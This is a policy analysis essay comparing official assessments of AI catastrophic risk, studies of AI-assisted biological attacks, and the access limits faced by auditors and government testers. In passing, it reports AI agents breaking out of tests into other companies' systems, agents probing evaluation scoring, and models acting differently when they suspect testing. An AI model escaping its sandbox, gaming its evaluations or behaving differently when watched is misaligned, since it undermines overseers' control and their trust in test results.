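
RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out. It gave no probability, but its list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction is more useful than a number would have been, because officials can watch for each requirement. The list offers limited reassurance, since a system that met only some of the requirements might still kill a very large number of people.

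### Biological attacks

In September 2023, Alstott told senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. RAND's experiment, published four months later, did not find that they helped. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan within seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team used only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two AI models. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI.

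Strictly, this does not contradict Alstott, because a model can assist an attacker and still add nothing to what a search engine would have found. But senators who heard the testimony were unlikely to have expected the result, and by the time it appeared, the order already required companies to report tests for this danger.

The experiment was also small. A simple comparison of four teams with eight has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, nearly two standard deviations. The result is good evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform attack planning, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. It is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

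RAND's later work expressed more concern. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that AI companies' safety tests were falsely reassuring because they were based on the assumption that an attacker needs practical skills that no one can learn from written instructions. They thought people could put much of this knowledge into words, and reported that three models released in 2024 gave accurate guidance on demanding laboratory work. However, they had no comparison group, so they showed what the models could explain but not whether a beginner could carry it out.

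*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate from the pooled data was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

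Hong and colleagues had a much stronger design than either RAND study, and their main result supports the view that written advice does not easily replace practice. But so few people in either group completed the whole set that the trial could have missed a real effect on completion. The models in the trial are also more than a year old.

### Findings, topics or access?

This record counts against the charge that donors dictated RAND's findings. If RAND had wanted to please a funder worried about AI and biology, it would have had little reason to publish the null result of 2024. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of policy. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions as the least promising, although Alstott had recommended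 such measures in 2023. They preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. They were surveyed in January and February 2025, as Trump was revoking the order, so their pessimism may have been partly about politics.

Donors probably had more effect on what RAND studied. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its gifts, and he put them into a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China, and a fund for studies of emerging technology and security. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). Other donors later helped raise about $38 million for RAND's *Canary*, a project with the non-profit METR to test AI models for dangerous abilities. About $17 million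 of that went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

Without this money, RAND would almost certainly have done less work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics of effective altruism complain that such spending draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. This can happen even if the studies are honest, because officials who read a dozen careful reports on one danger and none on another may conclude that the first matters more.

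RAND's access to the White House is harder to attribute to donors, because Matheny and Alstott had worked at the White House before the 2023 gifts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced the connections further back, to Matheny's time at the White House, when he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

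The foundation said it made its April 2023 gift partly because it had been impressed with Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET. A donor that picks people whose judgment it already trusts will usually get advice it likes without having to give instructions, even if everyone involved is sincere. The money also paid for staff, and an official who has to write a long order in a few months will welcome a competent draft from anyone.

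Records of who worked on the order, and which funds paid their salaries, would show how far this happened. Cruz asked for some of this information. His requests to RAND included the names of everyone there who had advised the government on the order, and of anyone whose work at RAND another organisation had paid for.

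## Why do official assessments of AI risk disagree?

RAND declined to put a number on AI risk for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2026 other official bodies described the danger in words, and their descriptions differed widely. In March the US intelligence agencies gave AI about one page of their Annual Threat Assessment, mostly on war and competition with China. In July the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that safeguards could not keep up, which it calls the central warning in its own summary of its *Preliminary Report*. At the end of August the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) listed AI among the threats that had emerged since the 2001 attacks.

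Two other documents belong in the comparison. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, published its second full edition in February. Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios of how AI might develop.

| Assessment | Commissioner | Authors | Question and period | Evidence | Conclusion on AI |
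|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Congress, by law | National Intelligence Council, with all the agencies | What threatens the United States, mainly in the next year? | Intelligence up to 14 March | A defining technology, with China the strongest competitor |
| House review, August 2026 | The committee itself | Members and staff | Are the agencies equipped for the next 25 years? | Hearings and briefings, some of them classified | AI could help terrorists and hostile states to attack |
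| UN panel, July 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | What does science show about AI's benefits and risks, now and later? | Published research and limited company data | Safeguards cannot keep pace |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Governments at a 2023 summit | More than 100 experts under Bengio | What can general-purpose AI do, and what are its risks? | Mostly published research | Today's systems cannot escape control for good, but the relevant skills are improving |
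| UK scenarios, 2026 | UK government | Government Office for Science | Which plausible futures should policy withstand? | Scenario-building | Five possible futures |

The conclusions in the last column are not stated as probabilities, so it is hard to tell how far any two of them conflict. The British scenarios describe situations to plan for, whether or not they are likely, so they can't contradict a forecast. The same office wrote an earlier set of five scenarios for the 2023 summit, with titles ranging from "AI disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a knife edge".

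### Does a short passage mean a small risk?

The brevity of the Annual Threat Assessment may not mean that the agencies are unworried about an AI catastrophe. The argument that they are unworried is that they have more secret information than anyone else, so they would have written about such a catastrophe if they feared one.

The document gives the argument some support. The U.S. Intelligence Community included threats where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future", so it could include a slow-building danger. It also warned readers not to assume that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. Someone who believed that AI was likely to escape human control within a few years would probably have pushed for more than a page.

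The 2026 document and hearing also contained no meaningful mention of AI-made disinformation or election interference, as Defense One noted. Senior intelligence officials had spent part of their 2024 annual hearing on both. Foreign governments were still producing such material, and European officials were still warning about it. The change came after the Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work on disinformation. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the omission that the risk from disinformation was low, and there is no better reason to make that inference about loss of control.

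The silence is only weak evidence that the analysts thought the long-term risk was low, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose analysts who thought the risk was low would write a short passage like this one 95 percent of the time, and analysts who thought it was high would do so 80 percent of the time because their instructions focus on the coming year. A reader who started at 50 percent for "low" should then move to about 54 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). Both inputs are guesses, but the result stays close to 50 percent unless analysts who thought the risk was high would usually have ignored their instructions.

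The AI passages mostly concern what other countries have done or are trying to do. They describe militaries using AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, and China spreading AI quickly at home and abroad. At the hearing, Gabbard described an August 2025 extortion campaign that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services. Intelligence agencies are good at following this kind of activity. But a system that escaped an American company's control would have no foreign government behind it, so the agencies' usual sources would probably reveal much less about it.

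The agencies have also written more than the public document. In its foreword, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". That offer covers every subject from fentanyl to the Arctic, so it isn't evidence that a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on AI exists. But governments seldom acknowledge NIEs, so the lack of a public one wouldn't be good evidence that none exists.

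### A longer period with the same enemies

If the one-year outlook were the whole explanation, an assessment with a longer outlook should pay more attention to loss of control. The House Intelligence Committee's year-long, bipartisan review is a useful comparison because it examined whether the agencies were equipped for the threats of the next 25 years.

The longer period made less difference than one might expect. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimated that about a tenth of the text concerned AI, and found that most of this was about terrorists using it. One of the twenty recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning rare events that few people expect. Members said that advanced models amplify existing risks, "most prominently in the terrorism space", and gave the example of help with building a biological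 weapon.

This is largely because the committee was reviewing the attacks of 2001, and its members described AI as something that would make the next such attack easier. The AI discussion draws heavily on one witness, Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. He told the committee that the situation with AI resembled the period before the attacks, when officials could not take seriously a threat that did not fit existing categories. The committee quoted him approvingly, but terrorism with weapons of mass destruction is one of the best-established categories in American intelligence.

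Members also wanted the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it away from terrorists. Gizmodo mocked this combination and found no specific measure in the review that would prevent an AI disaster. An agency can in principle pursue both aims by using a model it does not share, but the aims conflict if it depends on commercial models that anyone can buy.

### Two scientific panels and one chair

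The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, addressed much wider questions and had different rules for choosing the scientists who would write it. About thirty countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the scientists make the final decisions about the text.

The Secretary-General proposed forty people for the UN panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The General Assembly also limited the panel to civilian uses of AI. Much of the American agencies' passage is about military uses, which the UN scientists had no mandate to cover, and this explains a large part of the difference between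 the two documents.

The UN climate panel's member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and can weaken the text, but governments find it harder to dismiss sentences they have approved. Neither AI panel has to negotiate its wording with governments, so both can work faster and write more freely, but governments are less committed to what the panels publish.

The International AI Safety Report handles dissent by describing the range of expert views. Its first edition, in 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than averaging their views. But readers cannot tell how many experts held each view or who they were, whereas a footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) names the agency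 that disagrees.

A group can also avoid dissent by choosing a claim that few members would reject. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, summarised its position in Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A scientist who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 50 percent could both agree with that. Like the Rumsfeld Commission's statements about what North Korea could build, the claim is a good reason to pay attention to the risk but offers little help in deciding how much to spend on it.

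Bengio's two roles also mean that agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Both stress that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem the International AI Safety Report had called the "evidence dilemma" before the UN panel existed. The panels overlap only partly, since the UN panel has its own members from every region and a second co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa. It also covers subjects such as education, culture and child safety.

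Governments have accepted the panels more readily than the panels' conclusions. The General Assembly appointed the UN experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, but it voted five months before the experts reported. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, welcomed the findings warmly and said that "the cost of waiting is rising", but he had proposed the members, so his praise shows little about what governments think. Diplomats discussed AI in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the report was published, so they had little time to study it.

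The United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, after taking part in the first. These refusals are weak evidence that American officials dispute the science. Their delegate at the UN objected to who was doing the assessment, saying that the panel went beyond the organisation's mandate and competence.

### What officials said about losing control

The results of a survey of people from the same institutions differ from the agencies' one-page passage. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Eighty-seven percent were serving or former members of the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI under present conditions, supported and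 partnered on the project. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

Survey respondents were asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of those who answered said at least 10 percent. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends, so few respondents seem to have held the median view.

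Respondents gave much lower estimates on other questions. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. Many evidently thought AI could be outside human control without causing a disaster.

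The wording therefore matters, because "outside human control" describes both a system that takes over the world and a software agent that temporarily breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers. Incidents of the second kind became public in July and August 2026, within weeks of the survey's close on 15 July. DiMolfetta's headline presented the answers as a chance that "humans lose control of AI", which sounds much more like a takeover.

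The result is also not an estimate of what American officials believe. IST recruited people through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others, so even a perfect response rate would describe only the people it chose to invite. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took up to 50 minutes. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend the time, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave at least 10 percent. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 28 to 96 percent, depending on what the other 239 people thought.

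The most widely publicised finding rests on fewer answers. In its press release for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology announced that "a majority of national security experts" saw the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 people had given usable answers to both of the questions behind this claim. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. The majority is therefore 34 people, less than a third of the sample, and it would not be a majority without the 9 who chose the same range for both. Someone who chose "1 to 5 percent" for both might have meant a 2 percent risk and a 4 percent limit, which would put the risk below the limit.

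The survey is still useful because it shows that some experienced officials are seriously concerned about loss of control, which someone reading only the Annual Threat Assessment would not guess. The respondents answered before the summer's incidents, so they were not simply reacting to the news.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Another official assessment covers the opposite danger, that of moving too slowly. It comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which studies the security effects of trade and economic relations with China. Congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. In November 2024 the commission made the most ambitious AI proposal that any official American body had published. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI, cloud and data center companies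 would get multi-year contracts, and their supplies would receive the Pentagon's highest priority rating.

The published evidence did not support such a large government program. The commission documented heavy Chinese investment in AI but offered little evidence that Beijing was racing for AGI in particular, or that a government program would reach it faster than American companies. It also paid little attention to whether a race would make AI harder to control. Its mandate encouraged these gaps, because a body set up to study competition with China will naturally describe AI as part of that competition.

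Defenders have a reasonable case. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power. If he is right, a government that waits for proof of a secret Chinese program could lose the race before it finds that proof. The original Manhattan Project began under similar uncertainty, out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Later evidence has strengthened the claim that China is close behind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023.

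The wartime comparison also supports the critics, because Allied investigators found near the end of the war that the German program had never come close to a bomb. A small gap also doesn't reveal what the Chinese government is trying to build, only what Chinese companies can do. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the Annual Threat Assessment says Beijing aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. A country could reach that goal by selling cheap, useful models everywhere. The agencies' public emphasis on Chinese adoption of AI fits that strategy at least as well as a race to AGI.

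The case for some preparation is therefore much stronger than the case for a crash program. Congress could pay for better intelligence on Chinese laboratories, or for power and chips that would be useful anyway, without committing the country to a race. Several officials in the IST survey also disliked the Manhattan Project model because they thought it would make the government more dependent on a few companies. They preferred that government and industry share information.

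The recommendation gained authority as others repeated it. Harris and Harris cited it in 2025 as a sign of "growing calls for deeper government involvement", and used those calls to introduce their own study of how to run such a project. They also wrote that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised it in June 2024. Within five months of that, an idea from AI industry circles had become a formal recommendation to Congress, which a contractor then used to support its own argument.

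### Facts, mandates and tolerance for risk

Much of the disagreement would disappear if all these bodies answered the same question, such as how likely AI is to help kill 10 million people before 2050. To answer it, the intelligence agencies would have to look beyond the next year and the House committee beyond terrorists, while the UN panel would have to consider weapons and the China commission accidents in American laboratories.

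The officials' survey suggests that much disagreement would also remain. Its respondents disagreed widely, even though they all received the same questions and most had worked for the same government. Asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI system with human-level abilities, 39 percent were confident and 39 percent were sceptical. Some thought today's systems were overrated, while others expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, and twenty people said it would never follow. These are disagreements about facts, so evidence could in principle reduce them. Whether China is racing for AGI is also a factual question, and spies may be able to answer it sooner than the others.

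People who agree about the facts can still want different policies. In the survey, 35 percent of respondents said society should accept a catastrophic risk of less than 1 percent for the benefits of leading in AI, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Neither an intelligence agency nor a panel of scientists can decide for a government how much risk to accept.

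Timing explains a little more of the disagreement. The International AI Safety Report judged in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, and the intelligence agencies stopped collecting information for their assessment on 14 March. The UN panel published on 1 July. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Of the four dated assessments in the table, only the House review came out after that disclosure.

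## What can outside assessors see when companies control the models?

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's July 2026 incident was on the company's own computers, including records of what its agents did and what they wrote as they worked, so outsiders needed OpenAI's permission to check its account. Many AI assessors likewise have to ask the company they are assessing for data. Team B, by contrast, worked from secret files that the US government had collected on the Soviet Union, and Moscow had no say in which ones the panel read.

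A willing company can show an assessor far more than a satellite could, so relying on companies for access does not always leave outsiders worse informed. But the company decides how much to show and when to stop. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for an independent evaluation in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and publish without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing over time. An evaluator who can write freely about this year's model but has no assurance of seeing next year's does not meet the third condition.

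### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What the assessor sees | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product, with its safeguards | The model can do something dangerous, or a safeguard can fail | Whether the model is safe, and anything about unreleased models |
| Deeper technical access | Versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, its internal workings | How capable the model is when experts try hard to draw an ability out | Whether the company protects and supervises the model properly |
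| Internal documents | Training records, incident logs, security reviews, records of decisions | Whether the company followed its own rules, and how often things went wrong | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Interviews with staff | People's accounts of what they did and saw | Whether practice matches the documents, and where to look next | How common a problem is |

Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less access than showing that it is safe. An outsider with an ordinary account may be able to get round a safeguard, and one success proves that the safeguard can fail. But the company can close the account or threaten to sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, therefore favoured a legal safe harbor for outside evaluators.

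Tests alone give limited reassurance about rare failures. If an assessor runs a model 3,000 times and nothing goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be 0.1 percent, because at that rate a clean result would occur about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Over a million real tasks, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence. A company's records of real use cover far more tasks than most tests, so an assessor who can read them can look for rare failures directly.

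Documents and interviews work best together. Gladstone's anonymous source accused one company of gaming its safety tests. An interviewer can't confirm that, but someone with the training records could check whether the test questions were in them. An auditor who had the records but had never heard the allegation might not know which of thousands of files to open.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* against judging a company's overall risk from tests of one model, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Testing the public product would not have revealed these incidents.

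The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of its four levels, which it called the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which it recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third level nor the fourth was yet feasible. So in January 2026 even a good auditor with a cooperative client could not rule out that the client had misled it about something important. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the demand for audits, which makes their admission about the limits of current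 methods more believable.

### METR at OpenAI

After the July incident, the non-profit METR had an unusual chance to examine OpenAI's internal records. Its brief investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 agents had taken part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. Someone with only public access could not have established either point, because the number depends on OpenAI's logs and the motive depends on what the agents wrote as they worked.

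METR has no power to demand records, so it could examine only what OpenAI let it see. Its finding about motive is also limited, because a model's written reasoning does not always fully explain why it acted. To judge whether the company had the problem under control, a government would also need to know how many other incidents there were, which is hard to learn from investigating one.

Limits on what assessors can publish matter as much as limits on what they can read. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, and that METR had relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about the model's training. METR was right to tell readers this, because they could then decide how much to discount the report. Even with such a disclosure, though, readers can't tell whether the company vetoed anything.

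### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors whom the companies hire. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are effective. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

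This is close to how American companies check their financial accounts, but the accord lacks two important safeguards. The law requires a listed company to publish its auditor's opinion, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors. Under the accord, each company in practice chooses and pays its own auditor, which reports to the company's directors. The published commitments don't give the government or the public a right to read the findings, so publication depends on the company and the contract it signs.

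A company that fails its audit or never arranges one breaks no new law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, pressure has to come mainly from the directors, who may find it hard to ignore a written warning that could later appear in a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, but no one has tested whether breaking a promise under the accord would count as deception.

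The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce plans for their technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance.

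The auditors are scheduled to arrive a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. An auditor could use that month to influence the standards, but it would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped write. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract, so a government that counted contracts would learn almost nothing about risk.

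The auditors' terms of reference could also produce scoping bias. Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the models are dangerous. An honest auditor could report that every control worked as designed even if the company had no control for the most serious danger. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will help set the criteria for their own review. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when they found something unexpected. They also wanted findings to expire when the facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

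### Jay Clayton's task force

The officials who agreed the dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump said it would consult widely, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) includes consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among those to be consulted, alongside the AI companies.

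Clayton is well placed to understand the accord, because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies. His present job makes the arrangement more awkward, because the Director approves National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which are supposed to be free of political influence, and he also chairs the task force, where he negotiates safety commitments and has a stake in their success. If his analysts concluded that the accord was not containing the danger, they would be criticising their own director's policy. But he can ask the companies directly about matters that foreign intelligence would never reveal.

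Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. At its first official meeting, it agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside panel whose members the President appoints. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include loss of control, which the intelligence agencies' annual survey barely covered.

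The council's advisers will have the same trouble getting access, and the audits will probably come too late to help them. If the 120 days run from 15 October, they end on 12 February 2027, six weeks after the deadline for hiring auditors.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

Government testers avoid one of the auditors' problems because the companies do not pay them. The main U.S. civilian testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The cyber test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary for developers.

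Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before and after their release, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before release. But AISI relies on companies' goodwill because it can't compel them to share their models, and neither country's testers can stop a release.

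Britain is in a weaker position than the United States, although their formal powers look similar, because most of the companies are American. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. British access thus depended on the White House as well as the companies, and it could disappear and return within weeks without any change in British law.

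In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a Commons science committee was worried by claims that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, although developers had agreed to this at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. But a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and a peer added that it had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards. Each side is right about part of the record, as one would expect of a voluntary system, which can work well for years without guaranteeing that assessors can test the next model.

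Both bodies publish some results. In late 2024 they released joint reports on tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In 2025 the American center published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models. The cyber test under the June 2026 order is secret, so outsiders can't check how demanding it is. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he would publish a letter he had just received from AISI. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI warned in the letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, and called how far this would go "highly uncertain".

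Parliament has had more trouble getting answers. In September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director that the institute had not confirmed a requested meeting for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). The institute then offered a date when members would be away. The committee did question AISI at a hearing in October, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, Business and Trade Committee, 2026). It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, so the companies had to answer people who had seen their work from the inside.

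Other governments see less than Britain and America do. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of ten government institutes, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenyan staff designed tasks on fraud and impersonation for one exercise, but there is no record that they ran any models. A government in that position can influence what is tested but has to trust its partners' results.

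### The powers the Commons committee found missing

The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out its case for legislation on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identified ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide early access to models, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than they do.

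Even if a law gave AISI every new model a month before release, AISI could still be unable to check a company's claim that no one can steal the weights, because that depends on the company's buildings, staff and networks. The committee also listed controls on models that companies use only internally, and a power to stop deployment. Without that power, a tester who found something alarming would depend on the company agreeing to stop.

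Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through existing regulators. The government gave this answer in July 2025 when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A health regulator can examine a faulty medical tool in a hospital, but this approach does little about a model that causes harm during testing, before it has any users. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has not introduced them.

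The best argument against relying on a new law is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might delay its British release, and a developer that had already published its weights would have little to lose. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and refusing is more expensive there because the market is larger. A British power would still be useful because it would give a company that wanted to cooperate a reason to resist pressure from elsewhere.

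### Why companies restrict access, and what auditors propose

Companies have good reasons not to give outside assessors full access. Each additional person or computer with access to a model's weights creates another way to steal them. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and an auditor may soon work for a competitor. Some findings are also dangerous to share, since a full report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone else build one.

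Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. They propose that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors a summary. The public would get a redacted report, while directors, and in some cases regulators, would read the full one.

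Reading on site largely deals with the risk of theft, and confidentiality agreements and waiting periods between jobs can reduce the risk to trade secrets. The AI summary is less convincing, because the auditor would have to trust the system that wrote it, which the company might have built. With redaction, the company knows best which details are dangerous but also has the most to gain from removing embarrassing ones, so someone else has to compare the redacted version with the original.

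The risk that information could be misused is a much better reason to limit what is published than to limit who may examine it. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Publishing the discoveries so that everyone could check that assessment might help attackers. A few cryptographers with security clearances and no stake in the companies could check it in private and publish only whether they agreed.

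## Does the paying side sway experts, and which rules prevent it?

Cryptographers with no stake in the AI companies would make better reviewers only if a stake changes what experts conclude. Some of the clearest evidence that it does comes from criminal courts, where prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files and deceived them about the purpose. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced experts a two-day training workshop if they agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of sexual offenders. Some weeks later,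 each expert met a real attorney. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all received the same four files.

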